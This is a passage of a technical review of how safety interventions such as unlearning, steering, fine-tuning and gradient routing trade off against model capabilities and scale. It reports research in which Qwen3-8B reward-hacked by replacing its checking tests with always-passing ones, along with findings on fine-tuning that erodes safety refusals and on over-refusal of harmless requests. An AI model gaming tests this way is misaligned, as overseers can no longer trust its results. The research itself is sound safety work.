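Suppose the model has a billion weights and its safety is sensitive to weight changes in only 100 directions. A random change would put on average one ten-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so unrelated training should be harmless.

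Springer and colleagues argue that training doesn't stay on its initial course. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$-t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term may be at right angles to the sensitive directions while the second, which comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, points into them. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as $t^2$. The loss of safety grows as the square of that movement, $t^4$, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by 16.

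They call this damage "structurally inevitable", but the theorem assumes that the curvature points into the sensitive directions. They didn't measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much compute, and their main experiments don't test the fourth-power law. The theorem also describes plain gradient descent. A developer who keeps recomputing the protected directions can adjust the course of training, which may be why Sun and colleagues got much better results when they updated their reference gradients every few steps. So even if the theorem applies to real models, it doesn't show that every method must cause damage.

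In their experiments, Springer and colleagues use a simpler overlap score. They compress the weight change from fine-tuning into 4,096 numbers and put the result into the formula above without the factor of one half, estimating $F$ from 100 safe responses. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. A developer can compute it before any safety test, but only after fine-tuning the model, because it uses the fine-tuned weights.

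They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and graded their replies to 520 harmful requests on the same 1-to-5 scale. Six of the datasets gave these harm scores:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B: adapter | Qwen3-1.7B: all weights | Llama-3.2-3B: adapter | Llama-3.2-3B: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
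| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When training changed all the weights, the overlap score was high for the harmful examples and the bad advice, and substantially lower for most of the harmless data. The selected instructions, harmless examples that an earlier method had picked out by their gradients, damaged safety about as much as bad medical advice did, but their overlap score wasn't clearly higher than that of other harmless data. The 100 mathematics problems also made Qwen much less safe. With low-rank adapters, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

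The Llama results suggest that much of the damage depends on the training method. Training on the selected instructions raised Llama's harm score to 3.70 when it changed all the weights, but only to 1.18 when it used an adapter. The adapter may also have learned less from the data, and without scores for the new skills we can't compare the damage from the two methods at equal gains in skill.

Springer and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to disagree about whether safety has its own subspace. Safety might depend on a few sensitive directions that mathematics also depends on. One could test this by estimating $F$ from mathematical text as well and comparing the two sets of directions. The evidence that there are only a few sensitive directions is also weaker than it looks, because if each of the 100 safe responses supplies one gradient, the estimate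 of $F$ can have at most 100 sensitive directions out of 4,096, regardless of the model.

This kind of coupling can also be stronger in one direction than the other. How much mathematics training harms safety depends on how it changes the weights and how sensitive safety is to those changes, and the same applies in reverse to safety training. Suppose safety depends only on one weight, and mathematics depends slightly on that weight and heavily on another. Mathematics training that changes both weights could ruin safety, while safety training that changes only the first would barely affect mathematics.

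### Predicting the cost before intervening

Attributing a high capability cost to entanglement is circular if the cost is our only evidence that the model is entangled. We need a measure of entanglement that doesn't depend on the cost, preferably one that researchers can take before they intervene and that predicts the cost of several methods. Most attempts to find one come from unlearning, so they concern separating some knowledge from other knowledge.

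Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score for image classifiers. It uses each image's embedding $\phi$, the vector that the original model computes just before its final layer. For a retain set $R$ and a forget set $S$ with mean embeddings $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$, and an overall mean $\mu$,

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{R}\,\|\phi-\mu_R\|^2 + \operatorname{mean}_{S}\,\|\phi-\mu_S\|^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu_S-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

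The score is high when each set is widely scattered and the two centers are close together. If two equally large sets each have a variance of 1 and their centers lie at 1 and −1, the score is 2. If the centers lie at 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the score is 200.

Zhao and colleagues chose sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores and tried to make a model unlearn them with several algorithms. Every algorithm did worse on high-scoring images than on low-scoring ones. Methods that retrain the model to give wrong labels did particularly badly, probably because a wrong label for one image spreads to its close neighbors in the retain set. However, the three sets contained different images, so something else about the images could explain the result. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping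 the data fixed and varying the model. It also finds that unlearning does less damage when a version of this score is low.

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that average embeddings can misrepresent how two sets are arranged. For example, if the forget set forms two tight clusters on opposite sides of the retain set, the two sets can have the same average embedding. The score then becomes infinite, even though no forgotten image lies near a retained one.

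Their own study shows how easily a predictor becomes circular. They used four algorithms to make classifiers unlearn single images, and compared six possible signs of difficulty with a measure of how well the unlearning worked. Four of the six tracked the outcome, but researchers can measure those four only after unlearning. One of them, the model's accuracy on test images, had a rank correlation of more than 0.98 with the outcome for three algorithms on one dataset. A high correlation is to be expected, because the outcome measure includes the change in the model's predictions on test images. For the fourth algorithm, the correlation was 0.25, and on another dataset it was −0.33.

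Neither of the two signs available beforehand, an image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary and its similarity to the rest of the training data, predicted how difficult the image was to remove. Similarity to the retained data is close to what Zhao and colleagues mean by entanglement, so the two studies may conflict. However, removing one image is a very different task from removing 3,000.

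Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked inside language models for a better predictor. For each fact, they identify a circuit, the set of connections between model components that contribute most to the answer. They compare it with two reference circuits, one for facts that are easy to unlearn and one for facts that are hard. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the fact's similarities to the easy and hard references,

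$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

A fact whose similarity is 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.5 to the hard one has a difficulty of 0.29. The easy circuits mostly used early and middle layers, while the hard ones relied more on late layers, close to the output.

Cheng and colleagues then built easier and harder forget sets from the TOFU questions about invented authors. These are averages over four unlearning methods:

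| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

With the hard set, the models forgot less of the target material and lost more of what they should have kept. All four methods showed this pattern, so a weaker intervention can't explain it. This is decent evidence that some of this loss depends on how the model stores the facts.

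The score isn't fully independent of unlearning, though, because Cheng and colleagues found the easy and hard reference facts by running an unlearning procedure. When they used another procedure's loss, the new difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones. But the score had a correlation of −0.27 with a rival predictor, which measures how much small changes to the weights affect a fact's probability, so facts that are hard by one score tend to be slightly easier by the other. At least one of the scores must be missing much of what makes facts hard to unlearn.

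The same internal measurement can even predict opposite results for different methods. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that language models recalled a fact more easily when it had many strong connections to other facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method called WHP, this relation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25), so better-connected facts had become less likely to survive. A plausible reason is that gradient ascent on many related facts repeatedly changes the weights they share. Even an accurate measure of connectedness could therefore fail to predict the cost of unlearning unless the method is also known.

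### Dispositions that use knowledge

There is also a conceptual reason to expect some intrinsic cost, since many dispositions can't work without knowledge. For example, a model can't refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones unless it can tell them apart.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. It refuses whenever its estimate of the danger is above a threshold, and at first it refuses 80 of the dangerous requests and 18 of the harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold until the model refuses 95 dangerous requests, it also refuses 90 harmless ones. It gives up 72 useful answers to refuse 15 more dangerous requests. Changing only how the model acts on its estimate can't avoid this, unless the model has better information that refusal doesn't yet use. The model can still answer the 72 questions, but its score would fall on a test that included them.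 The models in *RULE* likewise refused too widely when their training included no similar questions that they should answer.

The fact that a disposition uses knowledge doesn't show that changing the disposition must damage that knowledge, because the dependence runs mainly one way. A model that loses its knowledge of chemistry will get worse at refusing dangerous chemistry questions. But a developer who removes the refusals only has to break the link between recognizing danger and declining to answer, which could leave the knowledge of chemistry intact.

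The cost of strengthening such a disposition can also be negative. If the developer improves the model's estimate of danger instead of lowering the threshold for refusal, the model refuses more dangerous requests and fewer safe ones. This improvement is partly a gain in capability, because the model has learned something about chemistry.

Other dispositions probably differ in how much knowledge they use. A model needs little knowledge to write shorter or more formal replies. But to resist a user's false claims and still accept good corrections, it has to judge which claims are true, and a model that can't will be either stubborn or sycophantic. If this argument is right, strengthening that disposition should have a higher intrinsic cost than changing tone or length, and the loss should appear mainly on questions where the model's knowledge is unreliable.

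## Experiments that separate crude tools from real entanglement

In the experiments so far, the correct answer isn't known. When arithmetic gets worse as sycophancy falls, for example, researchers can't look up whether the two were really entangled in that model. Some newer experiments deliberately build entanglement or separation into a model, so researchers can check their measurements against a known answer.

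### Planting a tie between two traits

A 2026 forum post describes a way to tie one trait to another. It is informal work by a single researcher, who calls it a proof of concept. The first demonstration tied writing in capitals to a love of owls:

1. Train a low-rank adapter that makes the model write in capitals, then freeze it.
2. Collect two answers to each of about a thousand neutral prompts, the model's normal answer and one it gave under an instruction to love owls.
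3. Train the model's own weights on the owl answers with the adapter attached, and on the normal answers with it detached, in alternating batches.
4. Remove the adapter.

Afterwards, Qwen2.5-3B behaved normally until something recreated the state that the adapter had produced. A steering vector, a newly trained adapter, six examples in capitals, and a reply that already began in capitals each did this and strongly brought out the love of owls. A system prompt telling the model to write in capitals did not, so testing only instructions would have missed the link between capitals and owls.

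The same researcher also tried to loosen a tie that nobody had planted, emergent misalignment, or the spread of bad behavior to unrelated questions. Each round trained a fresh adapter on bad medical advice. It then trained the weights underneath to keep giving the original model's answers on other subjects, whether or not the adapter was attached. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers after new training on bad advice, before and after five such rounds:

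| Bad advice about | Same field: before | Same field: after | Other questions: before | Other questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56% | 46% | 26% | 11% |
| Finance | 90.3% | 91.9% | 50.9% | 26% |
| Sports | 89.5% | 90.8% | 21.5% | 8.9% |

The model still learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, but the misbehavior spread at most about half as often. So the link between learning bad advice and misbehaving more widely was at least partly an accident of how the model had been trained.

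All these traits are dispositions, and the post reports no capability tests. To check a cost curve, a researcher could freeze an adapter that reduces sycophancy and train the weights underneath to make arithmetic mistakes only while the adapter is attached. A twin of this tied model would get the same training but with correct arithmetic throughout. Suppose steering then reduces sycophancy by 20 points in both models, and arithmetic falls by 8 points in the twin and 19 in the tied model. The tie would account for 11 of the 19 points, and the bluntness of steering for most or all of the other 8. If arithmetic fell by 8 points in both, the curve would have failed to detect a known tie. A weakness of this design is that the tied model has learned to give wrong answers but may still be able to work out the right ones.

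### Building a separation into the weights

Gradient routing is meant to confine particular knowledge to known weights. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the example, so that text about viruses, for instance, changes only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later delete. If ordinary unlearning damages other abilities because its tools are crude, this deletion should do little harm, since the developer knows which weights to remove. If two bodies of knowledge really depend on each other, deleting one should still do some damage, mainly to the subjects closest to it.

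*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the units clearly affected more than biology. The general damage was mostly temporary. After 32 training steps on web text and a short attempt to reteach the biology, the error was only 0.03 above its original level on web text, but still 0.18 above it on biology. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

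Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model did slightly worse on general subjects than an ordinary model, a drop equivalent to losing 5% of the training compute (6% in the paper's introduction). Restoring its performance on biology to the ordinary model's level took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology with RMU.

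A model trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles ended up worse than the ordinary model on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although it had spent more of its training on those subjects. A crude tool can't explain this loss, because no one altered the model after training. The loss is good evidence that some knowledge supports knowledge of related subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own small module. They report performance as a compute ratio, where 0.94 means a model predicts text as well as the ordinary model did after 94% of its training. With children's stories, the modular model had a ratio of 0.94 on general topics, compared with 0.96 for models that had never seen the unwanted topics. Training the modular model took no more compute than one ordinary run, though its MLP layers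 had up to 10% more active parameters. Training a separately filtered model for each of the five combinations of subjects took five times as much compute.

Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into a model with 800 million parameters. Turning up one module from zero to full strength restored performance on its subject to the ordinary level and left performance on general text unchanged. The capability cost curve was therefore flat in a model where training had created the separation. They add that clean separation may be impossible with any method if wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

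### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead describes moving knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer of these models contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each layer and continued training, letting biosecurity text update only the new experts and general text update only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU lightly to the remaining model.

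The table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's dangerous biology questions and on MMLU. The last column shows its biology score after further training on instructions that left out the life sciences.

| Model | Dangerous biology | MMLU | Dangerous biology after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| New experts in place | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
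| New experts deleted | 32.4 | 77.2 | 63.0 |

Deleting the experts lowered the MMLU score by 2.9 points, but the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2. RMU alone had no cost on MMLU, and most of its apparent forgetting disappeared with further training that taught no biology. The model without the new experts also regained about 31 points, so the old weights still held part of the knowledge. (The paper's headline figure of 42.8 comes from doing the further training first and deleting the experts afterwards, which only the developer can do.)

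Before the RMU step, deleting the new experts from another model, Intern-S2, lowered its MMLU score by 0.9 points and its dangerous biology score by 15.1. As a control, deleting the same number of old experts at random lowered MMLU by 0.8 points and dangerous biology by only 0.5. Nearly all of the small loss in general ability therefore seems to come from deleting experts of any kind.

The full procedure did more harm close to the target. On the ten MMLU subjects in biology and health, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after the same light dose of RMU alone. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%. Dangerous biology may depend on ordinary biology, or the biosecurity texts may have contained so much ordinary biology that the procedure moved that to the new experts too. Repeating the experiment with a narrower set of texts would help distinguish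 these explanations.

### Routing a disposition

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating. They gave Qwen3-8B number puzzles to solve in code. The model returned a solution and the test that checked it, so it could earn full reward by replacing the test with one that always passed. Attempts that an automatic monitor flagged as cheating changed only the first of two added adapters, while other attempts changed both. The researchers also trained the second adapter alone on a separate coding task so that it would work without the first.

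With the first adapter in place, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. After the adapter was deleted, the model almost never cheated, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and deleted the same one, the model solved as many puzzles but still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts. So the routing, and not just the deletion, had separated the cheating from the skill. Adding a steering vector during training reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and it made the model worse at the puzzles.

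Here a disposition and a capability developed in the same training run, and the developer could remove one and keep the other. But routing kept them apart as they formed. In an ordinary model, a similar disposition may have become mixed with the model's skills over a long period of training, and this experiment doesn't show whether anyone could separate them afterwards.

Routed models could also help calibrate ordinary tools. A researcher could leave the reserved weights in place, apply RMU as if they knew nothing about the model, and compare the damage with the damage from deleting those weights. If RMU did much more damage for the same lasting loss of biology knowledge, the extra damage would be due to RMU's crudeness.

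### Restoring the capability but not the old behavior

Another test starts with a model that an intervention has already damaged. The researcher trains it to behave like the original model on text unrelated to the target behavior, while checking whether that behavior stays changed. If the damage came from a crude tool, the lost capability should return without the old behavior, but if the two are entangled, they should return together.

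Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, call the reversible part of the change "recoverable drift". They first edit a model to weaken certain facts and then look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_u(\theta)\le b_u \ \text{ for every fact } u$$

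where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the changed one and $s$ a passage of unrelated text. $S_u$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer after a question about the fact, minus its value after a similar question that doesn't ask for the fact. The limit $b_u$ is log 2 below the original value, so the question may raise the answer's probability per token by at most half the original factor. The method rejects any recovery step that breaks a limit.

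The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use the average of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity scores:

| Version | Dangerous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Edited, no recovery | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Recovery with the limits | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Recovery without the limits | 44.6 | 64.8 |

Recovery restored 5.9 of the 10.5 points lost on MMLU without bringing back the dangerous knowledge, so more than half of the measured loss was avoidable. Dropping the limits restored only one more point of MMLU, about the size of the variation between runs, while dangerous knowledge rose by nearly 16 points. Keeping the knowledge suppressed therefore accounts for little of the remaining loss, at least in this procedure. The other 3.5 points didn't return even without the limits, though longer or better recovery training might restore some of them.

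Even after recovery, stronger unlearning lowered general capability more. Chen, Gong and colleagues tested several settings for the size of each edit. The gentlest left the dangerous knowledge score at 40.7% and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points. The most aggressive brought the score down to 25.9%, close to guessing, and lowered MMLU by 9.5 points. Either crude tools or real entanglement could produce this pattern.

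The suppressed knowledge may also still be in the weights. After 32 steps of harmless training, the model's forgetting score was 70.2%, compared with 48.4% for a version whose recovery was not limited. Researchers could also run the recovery test on a disposition. The reasoning models that lost accuracy after training on one-line refusals would be good candidates, because their old reasoning might return while they kept refusing.

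### Do different methods agree on which behaviors are costly?

Steering, fine-tuning and unlearning change a model in different ways. If the same behaviors had the highest capability costs under all three in the same model, the ranking would be more likely to reflect the model than any one tool. Rankings that differed between tools would probably be due to the tools themselves. A brief search found no study that makes this comparison.

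The closest work found was *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which used the same concept vectors for steering and for unlearning in two models with 7 billion parameters. Stronger steering improved scores on TruthfulQA but did not produce unlearning, so the two methods never reached the same gain on the same target. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) looked for side effects of editing, unlearning and training on reasoning examples, but used a different model for each. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behavior changed each of 67 behaviors, and is a good template for the steering part of the comparison.

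A full comparison could use a dozen dispositions in one model, from tone and length to resisting users' false claims, which should differ in how much knowledge they need. Fine-tuning would use the model's own replies that show the desired behavior. Unlearning would use replies that show the unwanted behavior as its forget set, so that it targets a disposition and not a fact. Each method would need at least five or six doses per behavior. The researcher could then compare the capability cost of all three methods at the same gain, say half of the achievable range in free text.

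*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists what an evaluation of steering has to measure: the target behavior across doses, the behaviors that should stay the same, and the loss of general capability. The same list would suit the other two methods. The researcher should choose layers, learning rates and stopping points on one set of questions and measure costs on another. The capability tests should include written mathematics and subjects close to each target, with a ranking reported for each test. Yang and colleagues ranked steering methods by different side effects, and the rankings agreed less in a model with 2 billion parameters than in one with 9 billion.

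Experiments need controls because some behaviors require a larger change to the model than others. Suppose that increasing refusal lowers a model's capability score by 9 points with fine-tuning and 6 with steering, while making replies more formal lowers it by 3 and 2. Refusal has the higher cost under both methods. Suppose also that unrelated training and random vectors that move the model equally far lower the score by 8 and 5 points for refusal, and by 2 and 1 for formality. Each behavior then costs one point more than its control under either method, so the agreement between methods shows only that refusal needed a larger change. Researchers should therefore subtract the control costs before ranking the behaviors.

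For two methods and $n$ behaviors, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of behavior $i$. With five behaviors, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant at the usual 5% level. With twelve, a correlation of about 0.6 is enough. Noisy costs would hide real agreement, so the researcher should first split the test questions in half and check that each method gives similar rankings on both halves.

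Repeating the study in a second model would help explain any disagreement between the methods' rankings. If steering gave one ranking in both models and fine-tuning gave a different one in both, the rankings would reflect the methods more than the models. Even if all three methods agreed, a shared flaw could be the reason, such as a tendency to shorten replies. Comparing their capability costs with those of prompting for each behavior would help detect such a flaw.

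## How model size changes the cost

Most of the experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model could lose more or less capability for the same change in behavior, depending on where the loss comes from. Young's geometric theory separates two possible sources and predicts that only one shrinks as models grow.

### Crowded directions and real overlap

A language model seems to represent many more features than its activations have dimensions, so it can't place them all at right angles. A safety direction and a capability direction may therefore overlap just because there are too few dimensions. Young calls this part of the overlap the packing residual. The rest, the intrinsic overlap, comes from the data. If two features depend on the same information, their directions stay close no matter how many dimensions the model has.

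Let $\gamma_i$ be the cosine between the safety direction and capability $i$ in an infinitely wide model. If $m'$ capabilities have no intrinsic overlap with safety, and their directions are random, the tax rate is approximately

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}, \qquad \tau_0 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2$$

where $d$ is now the width of the model (the length of its activation vector), not a dose. The second term arises because the squared cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$.

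Suppose $\tau_0$ is 0.1 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. The first two widths below are those of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows $\sqrt{1-\tau}$, the fraction of the largest possible safety gain that a developer can get without changing capability.

| Width | Crowding term, $m'/d$ | Tax rate | Share of safety gain without capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.93 |
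| 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.124 | 0.94 |
| 8,192 | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.94 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.100 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, extra width hardly helps, because crowding already did little harm. Width would matter more if there were thousands of unrelated capabilities. It also grows much more slowly than parameter count. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B but is less than twice as wide.

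Making a model wider doesn't reduce the crowding term if the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the width. A model with one such capability for every 20 dimensions has a crowding term of 0.05 at any size. If the number grows more slowly than the width, the term still shrinks. Larger models do acquire new skills, but there is no agreed way to count them, so it is hard to say which case applies. Young also concedes that the rate of decline depends on assuming random representations, while real models learn structured ones.

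Young proposes training a family of models of increasing width and measuring the squared cosine between the safety direction and each task's direction. If the value for a task keeps falling as width increases, its overlap with safety was due to crowding, and if it levels off above zero, the overlap is intrinsic. Young expects crowding to explain the overlap for arithmetic and translation. He expects intrinsic overlap for chemistry and for persuasive writing, where the skill of anticipating a reader's reactions serves both honest persuasion and manipulation.

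Nobody appears to have run this test, and it would be difficult. For a single unrelated task, the expected squared cosine is $1/d$, or about 0.0004 at a width of 2,304 and 0.0001 at 8,192. Two directions of pure measurement noise would have the same average, so a decline that matches $1/d$ would be weak evidence. A plateau well above $1/d$ would be more informative.

### Steering larger models

The studies that compare models of different sizes measure behavior and test scores, not angles. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered the chat models Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B and concluded that larger models are more resistant to the damage. They built vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviors such as power-seeking, and tried coefficients from −10 to 10. An unsteered Llama 3 70B graded the coherence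 of the replies to new questions. As the coefficient grew, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model.

That comparison is made at equal coefficients rather than equal behavioral gains. On multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors, the target behavior increased up to a coefficient of 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model, and peaked at about the same level in both. The larger model seems to need about three times the coefficient for the same effect, so we would expect less damage at any given coefficient even if it were no more robust. On the new questions, where Hao and colleagues measured coherence, steering made no clear difference to behavior in either model, so we can't use their scores to work out how much coherence is lost for a given behavioral gain.

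Their MMLU results point the other way. They steered both models with a coefficient of 2, using vectors built from different numbers of examples, and report these percentage changes from the unsteered score:

| Examples used | 1 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −4.8 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −17.3 | −12.4 | −13.8 | −7.4 | −8.4 |

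The paper labels these numbers "degradation", but a positive number such as +3.7 must mean an improvement. Hao and colleagues write that 89 examples worked best for the 8B model and 55 for the 70B model, and those settings have the highest numbers in their rows. With 89 examples, the 8B model improved slightly, while the 70B model lost 8.4%.

Stronger steering of the 70B model could explain this reversal. Hao and colleagues don't give the lengths of their steering vectors. If the 70B model's vectors were longer relative to its residual stream, the same coefficient would have pushed its activations further from normal. They also steered the 70B model at layer 29 of 80 and the 8B model at layer 15 of 32, so the disturbance had more layers to spread through in the larger model.

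However, the larger model would probably look worse if the two were compared at the same behavioral gain. At a coefficient of 2, the 8B model had reached its peak but the 70B model had not. The 70B model would need a coefficient of about 6 to match the 8B model's gain, and its MMLU loss would then be about 25% if the loss grew only in proportion to the coefficient.

The loss may also have little to do with knowledge. The two completions in each example differed in both the behavior and the answer letter, "(A)" or "(B)". A vector built from one example therefore pushes the model towards a letter, which would lower its score on any test with lettered options. Averaging over many examples cancels most of that push, which fits the steep improvement from left to right in the table. Some of the push may have remained in the 70B model's vectors. MMLU's development set also has only 285 questions,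 so the 8B model's improvement amounts to about ten questions at most. The claim about larger models therefore remains open.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) compared how easily Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B can be steered toward refusal. They took up to 100 refusal-related sparse-autoencoder features from each of several layers and looked for the smallest coefficient for each feature that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 12% of the features in the 2B model did not produce that increase at any coefficient up to 20, compared with 3% in the 9B model.

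But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and only 48% of the way through the 9B model. At about 85% of the way through both, the order reversed, with 27% of the features failing in the 2B model and 46% in the 9B model. A comparison at a single layer could therefore give either result. Khan, Channawar and colleagues left side effects on other abilities to later work, though they discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 because the text was broken.

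In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make models more likely to give a particular one-word answer, such as the name of a continent. The models came from Pythia, an open family trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences between sizes. Between the 160-million-parameter model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average increase in the answer's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The number of steerable concepts stopped growing at 2.8 billion parameters.

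These results measure gains, not capability costs, and most of the concepts are facts or word categories rather than dispositions. One further result does bear on cost. Billa measured how often a model's output layer, applied to the activations of an earlier layer, already picks the right answer. In three small models, steering concepts with higher scores tended to disturb unrelated prompts less for the same gain, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65. The average score also rose with size in the Pythia family, from 0.055 to 0.118. Steering might therefore disturb unrelated prompts less as models grow, but the link between score and disturbance comes from comparing concepts within one model and may not hold across model sizes.

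### Unlearning in larger models

Di Gennaro and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 models of several sizes about the invented authors in TOFU, then made the models forget some of those authors, using both SimNPO and their own method, MASC. Larger models memorized more, especially exact wording. For a model with $N$ parameters, the overlap with the correct answer grew as $N^{0.269}$ on the original questions and as $N^{0.111}$ on paraphrased ones. By these formulas, a model ten times larger would score 1.86 times as high on the original questions and 1.29 times as high on the paraphrases. The scores can't exceed 1, though, and the 7B model was already close to that limit on the original questions.

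After unlearning, models of all sizes remembered a similar amount of the material they were supposed to forget, and the larger ones scored higher on the material they were supposed to keep. The larger models had memorized more to begin with, so they also forgot more. MASC's similar end point is partly due to its stopping rule, which ends unlearning once few enough of the tokens to be forgotten remain dominant. SimNPO has no such rule and showed the same pattern.

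The larger models could have scored higher after unlearning even if they lost more. They very probably started higher, since the score includes questions about real authors and general facts, which larger models tend to know better. Suppose a small model falls from 0.50 to 0.47 and a large one from 0.70 to 0.64. The large model still scores higher, but it has lost twice as much. Di Gennaro and colleagues base their conclusion about size on the scores after unlearning. To compare costs, we would also need each model's score beforehand, and preferably the score of a model of the same size retrained without the forgotten authors.

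The larger models may also have forgotten less than their scores suggest. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of these people, which taught the models to answer most questions about the other half. They then made the models unlearn the answers to one kind of question, such as where a person works, for a chosen group of people.

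They tested the result both by asking the model the question directly and by having it continue the biography from the point where the employer's name should appear. With gradient ascent, the larger models became worse at answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, relative to their starting scores. The gap between the two tests widened with size, and SimNPO produced a similar trend. So a larger model can appear to have forgotten more on the usual test while retaining more of the information.

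If a large model mainly learns not to answer a certain kind of question, it changes less of what it knows, and we would expect less damage elsewhere. Its cost curve would look flatter than a small model's because the two models had changed in different ways, which would distort the comparison. The paraphrased questions that Di Gennaro and colleagues used might not reveal the difference, because they are still questions. However, all four models that Krishnan and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards, and a trend from 20 to 210 million parameters may not continue to 100 billion.

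The effect of model size could be confused with the effect of how often a fact appears in the training text. In the same experiments, some biographies appeared ten times as often as others, in many different wordings. In the 20-million-parameter model, unlearning reduced correct answers to below 20% for both groups, but the model kept about 20 points more of the frequent biographies than of the rare ones. Developers usually train larger models on more text, in which a given fact is likely to appear more often. A fact may therefore be hard to remove from a large commercial model because of the training data and not the model's size. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by training all four models on the same data, and the frequent facts were harder to remove at every size.

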